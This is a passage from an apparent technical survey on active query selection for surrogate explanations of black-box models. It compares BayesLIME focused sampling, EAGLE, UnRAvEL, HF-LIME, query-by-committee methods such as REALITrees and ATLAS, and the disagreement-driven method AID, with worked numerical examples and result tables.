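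If the network's probability of high risk is a straight line in u, the ends are ideal places to query. But if the probability is u², the network returns 1 at both ends, and the surrogate approaches a flat line at 1. This line fits every queried label almost perfectly, even though the network returns 0 in the middle. With a cut-off of 0.5, the surrogate predicts high risk everywhere, but the network does so only when u is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the inputs are uniform, fidelity is 29%. A large number of random queries would produce a flat line at ⅓, which predicts low risk everywhere and has a fidelity of 71%. Neither line is a useful explanation, but the random queries would reveal the poor fit.

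### Focused sampling in BayesLIME

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) turns LIME into a Bayesian linear model called BayesLIME. The noise variance at a perturbed input z is σ²/π(z), where the weight π(z) falls with distance from the input being explained. Given the same points, BayesLIME's posterior mean is identical to LIME's coefficients, so its contribution is a measure of uncertainty and a way to use it.

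The surrogate's uncertainty has two parts. Uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero as the number of queries grows. Uncertainty about the error term converges to the bias of the linear model, which is the mismatch between the best local linear fit and the black box, and no query rule can reduce that bias.

Their rule, focused sampling, works as follows:

1. Label a small random set of perturbations and fit the surrogate.
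2. Draw a fresh batch of random candidates.
3. Compute the surrogate's predictive variance for each, (zᵀVz + 1) · s² · N/(N − 2). Here N is the number of labels so far, V is the unscaled covariance matrix of the coefficients, and s² measures how badly the line fits those labels.
4. Pick a smaller batch at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(variance/τ), where τ is a constant.
5. Label the batch, refit, and return to step 2 until the explanation is certain enough or the budget runs out.

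The network's answers affect the scores only through s². Because s² is the same for all candidates, it cannot change their ranking, but it does change how strongly the draw in step 4 favours the highest-ranked ones. Suppose τ is 0.01 and two candidates have zᵀVz of 0.3 and 0.1. With s² = 0.01 and many labels, the first is 1.2 times as likely to be picked as the second, and with s² = 0.05 it is 2.7 times as likely. A worse linear fit raises s² and so concentrates the queries further on the directions that the linear model already ranked highest, which is a poor way to respond to a curved function.

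Slack and colleagues compared focused with random sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, using VGG16, a large image network, as the black box. Each method had 2,000 queries per image. Focused sampling converged within a couple of hundred queries, while random sampling took more than 1,000. Overall, they report a smaller speed-up, of up to a factor of two.

This result comes from a real network that is slow to query, so sampling efficiently is useful. However, it shows only that the surrogate's own estimate of its fit settled, and the u² example shows that such an estimate can look excellent on points the rule selected. Slack and colleagues also checked that focused sampling did not converge to a different explanation from random sampling. That makes the extreme failure unlikely on their images, but two linear fits can agree without being faithful to the network.

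The stability measure was how much the explanation changes between neighbouring inputs, relative to the distance between them. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which applies the same treatment to another local method called KernelSHAP, were on average 53% more stable than the originals. The difference was significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German Credit, a dataset of loan applications. Given the same points, BayesLIME computes the same coefficients as LIME, so the improvement presumably came from the choice of points. The measure compares different inputs, so it doesn't show whether two runs on the same input agree.

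BayesLIME's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. With 100 queries, its 95% intervals contained the coefficients from a run with 10,000 queries in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the data set. These intervals measure how precisely the method has located the best local line, so they can be narrow even if that line fits the network badly.

Slack and colleagues also estimate how many queries an explanation needs. The total is proportional to s² and inversely proportional to the square of the interval width the user wants, so halving the width takes four times as many queries. For images of the digit 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 5,000 additional queries at the loosest width and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. Since s² reflects the misfit, the explanations that need the most queries tend to be those where a linear surrogate is least suitable. A large estimate could be a reason to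 try a different kind of surrogate before collecting more labels.

### Keeping queries close to the explained input

In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) object that focused sampling does not account for how close a candidate is to the input being explained. A candidate's score depends on the weights of earlier points, through V, but not on its own weight π(z). The rule can therefore select a distant point whose label will have little effect on the weighted fit.

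An earlier method, UnRAvEL, handles this by rewarding closeness directly. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, fit a Gaussian process to the labels and choose the next query x to maximise

−‖x − x₀ − σ̄ε/ln n‖ + sₙ(x)

where x₀ is the explained input and sₙ(x) is the standard deviation of the Gaussian process at x. The first term pulls the query towards a randomly shifted copy of x₀. The shift is a random draw ε times σ̄, the average standard deviation of the features, and it shrinks as the number of queries n grows. Its typical size is 1.4σ̄ at the second query and 0.2σ̄ at the hundredth. Eventually the queries coincide with x₀. The search also stays within one standard deviation of x₀ on every feature.

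Unlike the linear formula with fixed noise, this rule takes the network's outputs into account when choosing queries, because UnRAvEL refits the Gaussian process after every query. If the outputs change rapidly along one feature, the refit can give that feature a shorter length scale, which raises the variance between labelled points in that direction and leads to more queries there. The rule adds a distance to a standard deviation, so rescaling the features changes the balance between the two, although Saini and Prasad describe the rule as free of hyperparameters (settings that a user has to choose).

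Saadatfar and colleagues published US-LIME in 2024 to increase LIME's fidelity on tabular data. According to Chugh and colleagues, it draws perturbations as LIME does, then selects those close to both the explained input and the black box's decision boundary, using class probabilities to judge closeness to the boundary. The selection therefore uses the black box's uncertainty, as the margin scores do, and doesn't involve the surrogate. The rejected candidates also count towards the query budget.

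Chugh and colleagues' own method, EAGLE, applies expected information gain to BayesLIME's model. With noise variance σ²/π(z), the formula for the gain becomes

gain(z) = ½ ln(1 + π(z) · zᵀVz)

so ranking candidates by π(z) · zᵀVz gives the same order. Suppose a distant candidate has zᵀVz = 0.4 and a weight of 0.2, and a nearby one has 0.15 and 0.9. Focused sampling favours the distant point, while EAGLE scores it 0.08 against 0.135 and picks the nearby one. EAGLE takes the top-scoring batch outright, without the random draw of BayesLIME. Its score doesn't contain the network's answers or even s², so the locality weight moves the queries inwards without making them respond to a curved boundary.

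Chugh and colleagues prove that the information collected after t queries with d features is at most a multiple of d ln(1 + t/d), so returns diminish. They also bound the error of the coefficients. Neither result shows an advantage over random queries. The first holds for any sequence of queries, because its proof uses only the size of the inputs and weights. The second assumes that the queries cover every direction at a steady rate, which random perturbations can also do, and that the black box is linear apart from noise. It therefore does not bound how far the surrogate is from a network that curves near the explained input.

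### Are information gain and BALD different rules?

The first account of EAGLE, *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* (2025), a workshop abstract, presents two criteria. One is expected information gain. The other is BALD, or Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, which picks the input where surrogates drawn from the posterior disagree most. (Disagreement among separately trained surrogates is the basis of committee methods.)

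For this model, the two are the same. BALD takes the entropy of the predicted answer and subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the coefficients were known. In the linear case, the predicted answer has variance xᵀΣx + σ², and knowing the coefficients would leave σ². The difference between the two entropies is

½ ln(xᵀΣx + σ²) − ½ ln σ² = ½ ln(1 + xᵀΣx/σ²)

which is exactly the expected information gain. This is no accident of the linear model. Both criteria measure the mutual information between the answer and the coefficients, and mutual information is symmetric: the answer reduces uncertainty about the coefficients by as much as the coefficients reduce uncertainty about the answer. If σ² is unknown, the criteria still agree as long as both refer to the same set of unknowns.

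The abstract nevertheless reports different results for BALD and information gain. BALD had higher stability on COMPAS (criminal records used to predict re-offending) and German Credit, while information gain had higher stability on two other data sets. On a measure of how strongly explanations react to small input changes, where lower is better, information gain scored 1.68 and BALD 0.84. Such gaps must come from something other than the criteria themselves, such as an approximation, a locality weight in only one of the two, or random variation between runs. If so, implementation details alone could change that measure by a factor of two, which matters when the same kind of measure is used to compare EAGLE with its competitors. The 2026 paper uses only information gain.

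### Stability from run to run

Chugh and colleagues compared the local methods on whether repeated runs on one input select the same five most important features. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Two runs with four of five features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. The black boxes were random forests for the four tabular data sets and neural networks for the two image sets, and each average covers 50 inputs:

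| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult (income) | Magic (telescope signals) | MNIST (digits) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| US-LIME | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

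EAGLE outperforms the other four methods in every comparison. Its lead over BayesLIME on COMPAS is small enough to be chance, given how much the results vary between inputs, but its other leads on the tabular datasets are large. Focused sampling performs almost the same as LIME on the tabular datasets and slightly better on the two networks.

EAGLE didn't beat GLIME on ImageNet, where GLIME scored 0.920, or Tilia on COMPAS, where Tilia scored 0.834. GLIME draws random points from a distribution concentrated around the explained input and never adapts to earlier queries. Tilia fits a small decision tree instead of the linear model. Both did worse than EAGLE on most other datasets, GLIME usually by a wide margin.

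The scores for UnRAvEL contradict its original evaluation. Saini and Prasad ran it 50 times on each of ten inputs per data set, with 100 queries per run, and compared it with LIME and with BayLIME, which adds prior knowledge about the coefficients. They reported Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity), so lower is better. On three classification tasks with support vector machines, UnRAvEL's distances were between 0.15 and 0.30, compared with 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME. On two regression tasks with tree ensembles, the standard version did better than LIME on one and slightly worse on the other, and a version with a linear kernel beat both.

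Both studies test LIME and UnRAvEL on Adult, but they rank the two methods' stability in opposite order. The studies use different black boxes and numbers of queries. Prasad co-wrote both, so a deliberately unfair re-implementation of UnRAvEL is unlikely to explain the reversal. On MNIST, where each image has 20 patches, UnRAvEL's average similarity of 0.148 is no better than the roughly 0.155 expected from picking five patches at random in each run. The later study may therefore have run UnRAvEL in a setting where it works poorly. Until someone explains the reversal, neither set of figures is a sound basis for judging UnRAvEL's stability.

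Chugh and colleagues also counted how many queries EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME with 500 queries. On a measure called D-efficiency, EAGLE needed 310 to 390, or 22% to 38% fewer. D-efficiency measures how far the queries have shrunk the posterior, which is what EAGLE maximises at each step by choosing queries for information gain, so it had a built-in advantage on this measure. It had less of an advantage on a measure of whether the coefficients keep their signs and ranks across runs, where it needed 52% to 88% fewer queries.

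These savings must be weighed against the time it takes to choose the queries. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. LIME takes about 0.2 milliseconds per extra query, so it could make about 40,000 random queries in 8.2 seconds. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so LIME's coefficients would then be about nine times as precise as with 500. For a fast black box such as this random forest, random sampling is probably the better use of the time. For a slow or paid network, the number of queries matters more, and EAGLE's extra time may be well worth it.

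None of these figures measures fidelity. Saini and Prasad claim better local fidelity for UnRAvEL but measure stability, and Chugh and colleagues report stability and information. A method that always returned the same five features would be perfectly stable without querying the network. Stability can also come from the prior. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened EAGLE's prior, which pulls all coefficients towards zero, the explanations became more consistent up to about ten times the default strength, but a stronger prior does not in itself make a surrogate more faithful.

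In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on data where they knew which features decided the class in each region. They used a small decision tree to divide inputs with eight features into six regions, and gave each region its own linear rule based on three of the features. They then trained random forests and boosted trees on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region. LIME mostly selected the three features that the tree used to divide the regions, and in several regions it missed the features that decided the class locally. For one region, they drew the perturbations from a distribution a tenth as wide, and LIME then recovered the right features for the random forest. More queries at the original width would have reduced the uncertainty in LIME's explanation without correcting it.

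### Changing the surrogate instead of the queries

If the remaining error comes from the surrogate's linear form, changing the surrogate might help more than choosing better queries. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tested this in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* with HF-LIME, which replaces LIME's linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS joins straight pieces at bends, so a coefficient can differ on the two sides of a bend. LIME also samples points widely and gives distant ones less weight, whereas HF-LIME samples directly from the neighbourhood of interest. HF-LIME takes this approach from LEMON, a 2023 method that keeps the linear surrogate, so comparing LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME separates the effect of the sampling from the effect of the surrogate.

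Shrestha and colleagues measured fidelity as the root mean squared error between the probabilities of the surrogate and the black box on 50,000 new points around each input. This measures fidelity more directly than any of the stability measures, although it isn't the share of points where the two models predict the same class. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's.

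Those averages combine three kinds of black box. Averaging the published errors over five data sets and six neighbourhood sizes, separately for neural networks and random forests, gives a different picture for each:

| Black box | LIME | LEMON: local sampling, linear surrogate | HF-LIME: local sampling, MARS surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.361 | 0.181 | 0.150 |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.080 | 0.045 |

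For neural networks, the new sampling halved the error, and the new surrogate removed 17% of the remaining error. For forests, the new surrogate removed 44%. At LIME's default neighbourhood size, MARS lowered the networks' average error by only about 5% and raised their error on the breast cancer data from 0.228 to 0.287.

LEMON achieved its large gain over LIME without active learning. It draws its points from the neighbourhood in which Shrestha and colleagues then measured the error, without using the surrogate's uncertainty or the network's answers to place them. LIME places many of its points elsewhere. Part of the improvement therefore comes from matching the test distribution, much as Craven's tree did better when its queries followed the data. An active method that beats LIME should also have to beat LEMON's local sampling before its gain is credited to its selection rule.

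These errors can't be ranked directly against the savings from BayesLIME and EAGLE because they are measured on different scales. Better queries can bring a linear surrogate to its best fit with fewer labels, while MARS can improve on that best fit. However, each bend in MARS adds a term to the explanation, which makes it harder to read. Shrestha and colleagues consider MARS about as interpretable as a linear model, but their comparison doesn't control for the size of the two surrogates.

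Shrestha and colleagues cite a 2024 method, BMB-LIME, that combines the two approaches by joining MARS to BayesLIME's treatment of uncertainty. The query rule would have to change along with the surrogate, because MARS can bend only at feature values that occur among the labelled points. In the u² example, the linear rule queries only the two ends, so MARS would have no middle point at which to bend and would fit the same flat line.

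## Choosing queries where several surrogates disagree

We can calculate a linear surrogate's uncertainty with a formula, but a decision tree gives only the class proportions in its leaves, which are a poor measure of uncertainty. Instead, we can compare several surrogates, called a committee. If five trees all fit the network's outputs so far but classify a particular patient differently, those outputs aren't enough to determine how the network will classify that patient, and we can find out by querying it.

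### Query by committee

The idea comes from Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, who published it in *Query by Committee* (1992). They start from the version space, which is the set of all models that reproduce every label collected so far. In the threshold example, it is the interval that still contains θ. The best query is one on which half the version space predicts each class, because either answer then rules out half of the remaining models. For most kinds of model nobody can measure the two halves directly, so Seung and colleagues sample the version space instead:

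1. Draw an even number of models at random from the version space.
2. Find an input that half of these models put in one class and half in the other.
3. Query that input, add the label and draw a new committee.

As the committee grows, this approaches exact bisection, which gains one bit per query. According to *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019), exact bisection would require an infinitely large committee and an unlimited supply of inputs, and drawing many members soon takes too much computation.

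A committee of two models gets most of the benefit. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analysed a version that takes random inputs one at a time, draws two models for each, and requests the label only if the two disagree. If a share F of the version space predicts class 1, they disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest for an even split. In the threshold example, the requested labels provide an average of 7/12 of a nat, or 0.84 bits, which is 84% of the information a label provides under bisection.

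In both problems that Seung and colleagues studied, the error fell exponentially with the number of queries, far faster than with random inputs. One problem was the threshold example, and in the other, a perceptron (a classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero) learned to imitate another perceptron. The oracle in the second problem was therefore a very small neural network, but the model fitted to it had exactly the same form. After few queries, the two-member committee's error was still very close to the error with random inputs.

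Freund and colleagues prove the exponential decline for any class of models of limited complexity, as long as the expected gain per query never falls below some fixed amount. Their bound is loose at small budgets. If the learner predicts with a threshold drawn at random from the remaining interval, the theorem guarantees an error below 1%, with 95% confidence, after nearly 500 labels, whereas random queries reach an average error of 1% after about 65. The theorem shows how slowly the number of labels grows as the target gets stricter, which may matter little to someone with a few hundred queries.

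Drawing candidates at random also directs more queries to the groups on which the surrogates disagree most often. Suppose the network applies one unknown age threshold to men and another to women, with ages scaled to run from 0 to 1. After three bisection queries about women, the interval that could contain the threshold has length 1/8 for women and still 1 for men. The midpoint of either interval splits the version space evenly, so a rule based only on how even the split is could keep choosing queries about women indefinitely while the errors on men remain. With random candidates, two members disagree about a man with probability 1/3 and about a woman with probability 1/24, so most queries are about men. Freund and colleagues use a similar example to show that a high information gain doesn't guarantee a falling error. Methods that rank a whole pool and take the most disputed candidate don't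 have this safeguard.

Both analyses assume that some model in the class reproduces the target perfectly. Small trees usually can't do this for a network, so after enough queries the version space is empty. The committee then has to consist of trees that fit well but not perfectly, and the guarantees no longer apply.

The assumption also affects when to stop querying. If it holds, the chance that two random members disagree about a random input equals the chance that a random member is wrong about it, so the learner can estimate its error without further labels. For example, after 20 labels, 206 candidates in a row without a disagreement are enough to conclude with at least 95% confidence that the error is below 5%. But if no tree fits the network, the members can agree and all be wrong. The narrow strip from the bisection example causes a similar problem even when a tree does fit. Until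 a query lands in the strip, ordinary trees all predict class 0 everywhere, so there is no disagreement to direct queries there.

### Measuring the disagreement

With more than two members, the usual measure is vote entropy. If V(c) of k members vote for class c, then

vote entropy = −Σ (V(c)/k) ln(V(c)/k)

summed over the classes that receive votes. For two classes, one can also code the votes as 0 and 1 and take their variance. For five trees, the two measures are:

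| Votes | Vote entropy (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.673 | 0.24 |
| 4–1 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, a follow-up to their 1995 work, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) divide the entropy by its maximum, so it always lies between 0 and 1. A 3–2 split then scores 0.97.

The two measures rank these splits identically, but they can differ when the members return probabilities. Suppose five trees give one patient high-risk probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another patient 0.10, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The votes split 3–2 on the first patient and 4–1 on the second, so vote entropy ranks the first higher. The variance of the probabilities is 0.0003 for the first and 0.099 for the second, so variance ranks the second higher. Vote entropy is the better match for fidelity, which counts matching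 classes. Variance makes more sense if the surrogate should reproduce the network's probabilities, or if the network predicts a number.

Unlike the entropy of a single model, vote entropy also separates doubt about which label to predict from randomness in the label itself. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate this with a machine that flips coins of different colours, where the learner predicts heads or tails from the colour. Four models put the red coin's chance of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. Their average entropy is high, at 0.98 bits, but all four predict heads, so the vote entropy is zero. For the blue coin, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The average entropy is 0.99 bits, but the vote splits evenly. More flips could change the prediction for the blue coin but probably not for the red one.

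Trees fitted to random resamples of the labels would practically always predict high risk in the leaf with 600 high-risk and 400 low-risk labels, so a committee of them would query elsewhere. In the leaf with six high-risk and four low-risk labels, about one resample in six has a low-risk majority. In the pure leaf with three high-risk labels, every resample of its labels is identical, so the trees agree despite having little evidence, unless the resampling happens to move the leaf's borders. If each member instead drew its share of high risk from the Bayesian posterior, one in 16 would predict low risk there. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan build their committees this way.

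### How the members come to differ

Drawing trees at random from a version space is difficult. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) describes the main limitation of query by committee as working only for models that can feasibly be sampled. In 1998, Abe and Mamitsuka proposed two substitutes for this random sampling, using C4.5, a tree-building algorithm similar to CART. Query by bagging fits each tree to a random resample of the labelled inputs, drawn with replacement. Query by boosting fits the trees in sequence and gives more weight to the inputs that earlier trees got wrong.

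Resampling makes sense when people supply the labels, because any label might be a mistake. It makes less sense when a network supplies them, because each resample leaves out about 37% of the labelled inputs, so a committee member may contradict labels the network has already given. The committee can then disagree about an input close to a labelled one simply because some members were not trained on that label.

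Greedy tree-building is another source of disagreement. Suppose the network predicts high risk if exactly one of two yes/no conditions holds, and the records contain 18 other yes/no features that don't matter. Neither condition separates the classes by itself, so CART chooses its first split by chance and picks one of the two relevant features only about one time in ten. Resampled trees may start with different features and disagree about many patients. Yet a tree with four leaves reproduces the network exactly, and a search through all small trees would find it with enough labels. Much of the disagreement comes from the tree-building algorithm and is a poor guide to where the network's answers are still uncertain.

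### A committee of bagged trees with a network as the oracle

Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu tried to deal with this instability in *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency* (2018). They assumed queries are limited, because they cost money or because a company might find frequent queries suspicious, and they wanted a tree that was small as well as faithful.

Their baseline was query by bagging, which selects the candidate on which the committee's vote is most evenly split. They compared it with two of their own methods, both called Reverse Engineering Approximate Learning (REAL). The first keeps the bagged committee but favors queries that are unlikely to make the tree grow. The second replaces the committee with a support vector machine fitted to the same labels. It picks candidates close to that machine's decision boundary, with the same preference for a small tree, so a more stable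 model selects the tree's training data.

The preference works through the leaves of the current tree. Each leaf a has a prototype μₐ, which represents its labelled inputs. The method estimates the probability that a candidate x belongs to leaf a as

exp(−β d(x, μₐ)) / Σ exp(−β d(x, μ_b))

where d is a distance, the sum runs over all leaves b, and β sets how sharply the probability favours the nearest leaf. A candidate's score is the highest of these probabilities. If β is 1 and there are three leaves, a candidate at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the prototypes scores 0.67, and one at equal distances scores 0.33. The method chooses the first because it resembles the typical case of one leaf and probably won't force a new split. The drawback is that such a query is also less likely to reveal that the tree needs one.

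Zhou and colleagues used four public data sets: banknotes (genuine or forged), fetal heart recordings (normal, suspect or pathologic), phishing websites, and smartphone sensor readings from six human activities. For each, they trained five black boxes: a support vector machine, logistic regression, a decision tree, naive Bayes and a neural network with ten hidden units. The budget was at most 10% of the number of cases used to train the black box. They measured fidelity on separate test cases and averaged it over ten runs. With the neural network as the oracle, the results were:

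| Data set | Cases | Largest budget | Bagged trees | Bagged trees, small-tree preference | Support vector machine, small-tree preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1,372 | about 68 | 91.7%, 5.8 leaves | 90.3%, 5.6 leaves | 90.8%, 4.1 leaves |
| Fetal heart recordings | 2,126 | about 106 | 92.5%, 5.4 leaves | 92.9%, 4.9 leaves | 91.1%, 4.6 leaves |
| Phishing websites | 2,456 | about 122 | 92.3%, 7.7 leaves | 92.2%, 8.1 leaves | 93.3%, 7.5 leaves |
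| Smartphone activities | 10,299 | about 257 | 78.8%, 10.2 leaves | 78.4%, 8.9 leaves | 76.6%, 10.0 leaves |

Results were similar for the other black boxes. Over all 20 combinations of data set and black box, average fidelity was 88.4% for the plain committee, 88.3% for the committee with the preference and 87.7% for the support vector machine. The average numbers of leaves were 7.2, 7.1 and 6.5, respectively.

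The small-tree preference hardly affected the bagged committee, giving a smaller tree in nine of the 20 combinations and a larger one in eight. For the committee, Zhou and colleagues apply the preference only among candidates that tie for the most even vote, so there may rarely have been many to choose from. With the support vector machine, they allow a slightly wider group of candidates, and the trees were smaller than the plain committee's in 15 of the 20 combinations. On the smartphone data, they were smaller for only one of the five black boxes. On the fetal heart data, the smaller trees had about two percentage points lower fidelity on average.

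These are some of the few results for committees with a trained network as the oracle, but they don't show what a committee adds. Zhou and colleagues leave out random sampling because they state that their active baselines were significantly better, but they give no figures. The design would also have made a large difference hard to find. In all four data sets, the pool was only twice the largest budget, so every method ended up labelling about half of it, and even two random halves of a pool share about half their inputs.

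### REALITrees: a committee of all near-optimal trees

Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, remove the accidents of greedy tree-building by searching for the members exhaustively. (They also call their method REAL, but it has no connection with the one by Zhou and colleagues.) Their committee is the Rashomon set, which contains every tree that does almost as well as the best one. Each tree gets a score, and lower is better:

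score = share of labels the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

The set contains all trees whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and gets 10% of the labels wrong. Its score is 0.10 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.165, so a tree with four leaves can get up to 12.5% wrong and a tree with six leaves up to 10.5%. A recent algorithm can list all such trees up to a given depth, and on many data sets there are more than 100,000.

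REALITrees then computes vote entropy with weighted votes. Each tree's weight is proportional to exp(−β × score), where β now controls how strongly better trees count. For example, suppose β = 100 and five trees split 3–2, with the three majority trees scoring 0.16 and the two minority trees scoring 0.15. Lower scores are better, so each minority tree has 2.7 times the weight of each majority tree, and the minority gets 64% of the vote. The weighted vote entropy is 0.651 nats, compared with 0.673 without weights.

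The weights seem to have made little difference in practice. Nguyen and colleagues calculate an effective committee size, which equals the number of trees if all weights are the same and shrinks as the weight concentrates on a few trees. For COMPAS, the criminal-records data, the set had 103,922 trees and an effective size of 103,899. The two numbers are similarly close for the other data sets, so the query rule must depend mostly on which trees are in the set.

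The tests of REALITrees used 20 data sets, with 25 runs on each and 20 labelled cases at the start. The comparison methods included random sampling and committees of 100 trees from a random forest. The tests measured how many labels each method needed to reach 70%, 80% and 90% of the total gain in accuracy that the pool allowed. REALITrees typically needed less than half as many labels as random sampling. The forest committees matched that on some data sets, but on others they needed more than twice as many labels as random sampling. This fits the suspicion that disagreement between resampled greedy trees is an unreliable guide.

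The labels in these experiments were the recorded classes in each data set, not a network's outputs, so the accuracy results may not all carry over to surrogates. Nguyen and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data that help to judge which ones do. Each case had 20 yes/no features, and the labels followed either the rule from the example above, where exactly one of two conditions holds, or a linear rule that a small tree can't match. When they flipped some of the labels at random, REALITrees' advantage over the forest committees grew until the noise became extreme. A network's labels contain no such noise, so there is little reason to expect this benefit with surrogates.

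The purely linear rule is a much closer analogy to a network and a small surrogate, because its labels are noise-free but the best small tree fitted to all 500 cases got only 84.6% of them right. On this data every tree committee did worse than random sampling, though the gap was smaller for REALITrees than for the forest committees.

Committees can also do badly when a small tree can represent the rule exactly. In another experiment, the class depended on whether an even number of three particular features were switched on, a rule that fits in a tree with eight leaves. With a pool of 100 cases and up to 26 irrelevant features, all the tree committees at first did worse than random sampling, and REALITrees trailed even the forest committees. When there are so few labels, many small trees fit them by coincidence, and the committee uses its queries to tell those trees apart. REALITrees recovered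 as labels accumulated, but a small query budget may run out before that happens.

The exhaustive search is also slow. On the 20 data sets, the median run took about 4,900 seconds, compared with about 500 for the forest committees and 390 for random sampling. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this time is negligible next to the cost of an expert's label, but their argument is much weaker when a fast network supplies the labels.

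### ATLAS: a committee of sparse networks

Instead of trees, the committee in *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) consists of small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. A penalty on the flow of information during training leaves each network with a few internal variables and few connections between them, so a researcher can read it as a diagram of which variable affects which.

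The task was to find out how a simulated learner makes decisions. The learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sometimes receives a reward. A query is a whole experiment, namely a schedule that fixes in advance which choice would earn a reward at each step. ATLAS constructs these schedules instead of taking them from a pool:

1. Train 128 sparse networks with different penalties and random starting weights on the experiments so far, and select a small committee from them, with a preference for networks that predict well.
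2. Start from a random schedule and flip its rewards one at a time, keeping each flip that increases the committee's disagreement.
3. Repeat step 2 from 128 random starting points and keep the best schedule.
4. Run that schedule on the simulated learner, add its choices to the data and return to step 1.

ATLAS measures disagreement by generating choices from one member and comparing their log-likelihood under that member and under another. Suppose one member picks the left option with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. The first member's choices have an average log-likelihood of −0.325 under its own probabilities and −0.693 under the other's, a difference of 0.368. When the second member generates the choices, the difference is 0.511, so this choice contributes the mean of the two, 0.44, to the average disagreement. Steps 2 and 3 use only the members' own simulated choices,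 so the search for a schedule requires no queries.

ATLAS needed 5 to 10 times fewer experiments than random reward schedules to reach comparable results. After 100 experiments, it had recovered the correct diagram in all eight runs for each of two simulated learners, while random schedules needed 1,000. It also did at least as well as the kind of schedules experimenters design by hand.

The oracles were two simulated learners, again not trained networks. Both follow a few short equations whose structure a sparse network can represent exactly, so ATLAS worked under nearly the conditions that the original theory assumes. Éltető and colleagues cite studies in which random experiments did better than active selection because the candidate models were too restrictive. The learners also choose partly at random, unlike a classifier with fixed weights, so repeating a similar experiment gives ATLAS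 new information.

ATLAS also replaced the sparse committee with ordinary recurrent networks, while keeping a sparse network as the final model. Performance was slightly worse, but the difference was significant only for predictions in new experiments. Most of the gain in this setting therefore didn't depend on readable committee members. A committee of larger models might also be able to choose queries for a surrogate tree that has to stay small, although ATLAS did not test trees.

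## Choosing queries where the surrogate is expected to contradict the network

A surrogate's uncertainty and a committee's disagreement both depend on the labels collected so far, so neither can reveal a mistake if those labels contain no evidence of it. Suppose one leaf of a tree covers non-smokers over fifty. The network puts almost all of them at low risk, but it predicts high risk for the 2% who take a certain drug. Forty random queries in this leaf miss all the patients on the drug with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. If they do, the leaf holds forty low-risk labels, and the tree confidently predicts low risk for every patient in it, including those on the drug. As with the narrow strip, a committee fitted to the same labels will almost certainly be unanimously wrong about these patients.

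A more direct approach is to query inputs that the surrogate and the network classify differently. The probability of drawing such an input from P is 1 minus the fidelity, so on average one random query in ten finds a disagreement at a fidelity of 0.90, and one in a hundred at 0.99. Random queries therefore find fewer errors as the surrogate improves, and a rule that could find the remaining ones would be most useful late in the process. Checking whether the two models disagree about an input uses a query, because it requires the network's label, so the rule has to predict disagreement from other information.

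### AID: learning from past contradictions

Hoang, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *AID*, designed their method for a hospital that uses a diagnostic network on someone else's server. Each query costs money and exposes a patient's record, so the hospital wants to learn as much as it can from a few. The method predicts new disagreements from old ones:

1. Query a first set of records and fit the surrogate to the network's probabilities.
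2. For every record queried so far, compute the divergence between the two models' probabilities, and mark the record if it exceeds a threshold ζ.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from the record's features.
4. Apply this classifier to the unqueried records and draw the next queries from those it expects to be marked.
5. Refit the surrogate, recompute the marks, train a new classifier and return to step 4 until the budget runs out.

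Step 4 uses no queries, because the classifier needs only the features. In the example, one early query about a patient on the drug would produce a mark, and with a few more the classifier could learn that the drug predicts a contradiction. If no early query is about such a patient, the classifier has no mark to learn from. AID can find more contradictions of the same kind after the first, but it relies on chance or on a similar error elsewhere to find that first one.

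The divergence in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the surrogate gives high risk a probability of s and the network gives it p, then

divergence = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

This measures how far apart the probabilities are, which can be a poor guide to whether the classes differ:

| Network's probability of high risk | Surrogate's probability | Same class? | Divergence |
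|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.43 |
| 0.55 | 0.49 | No | 0.007 |

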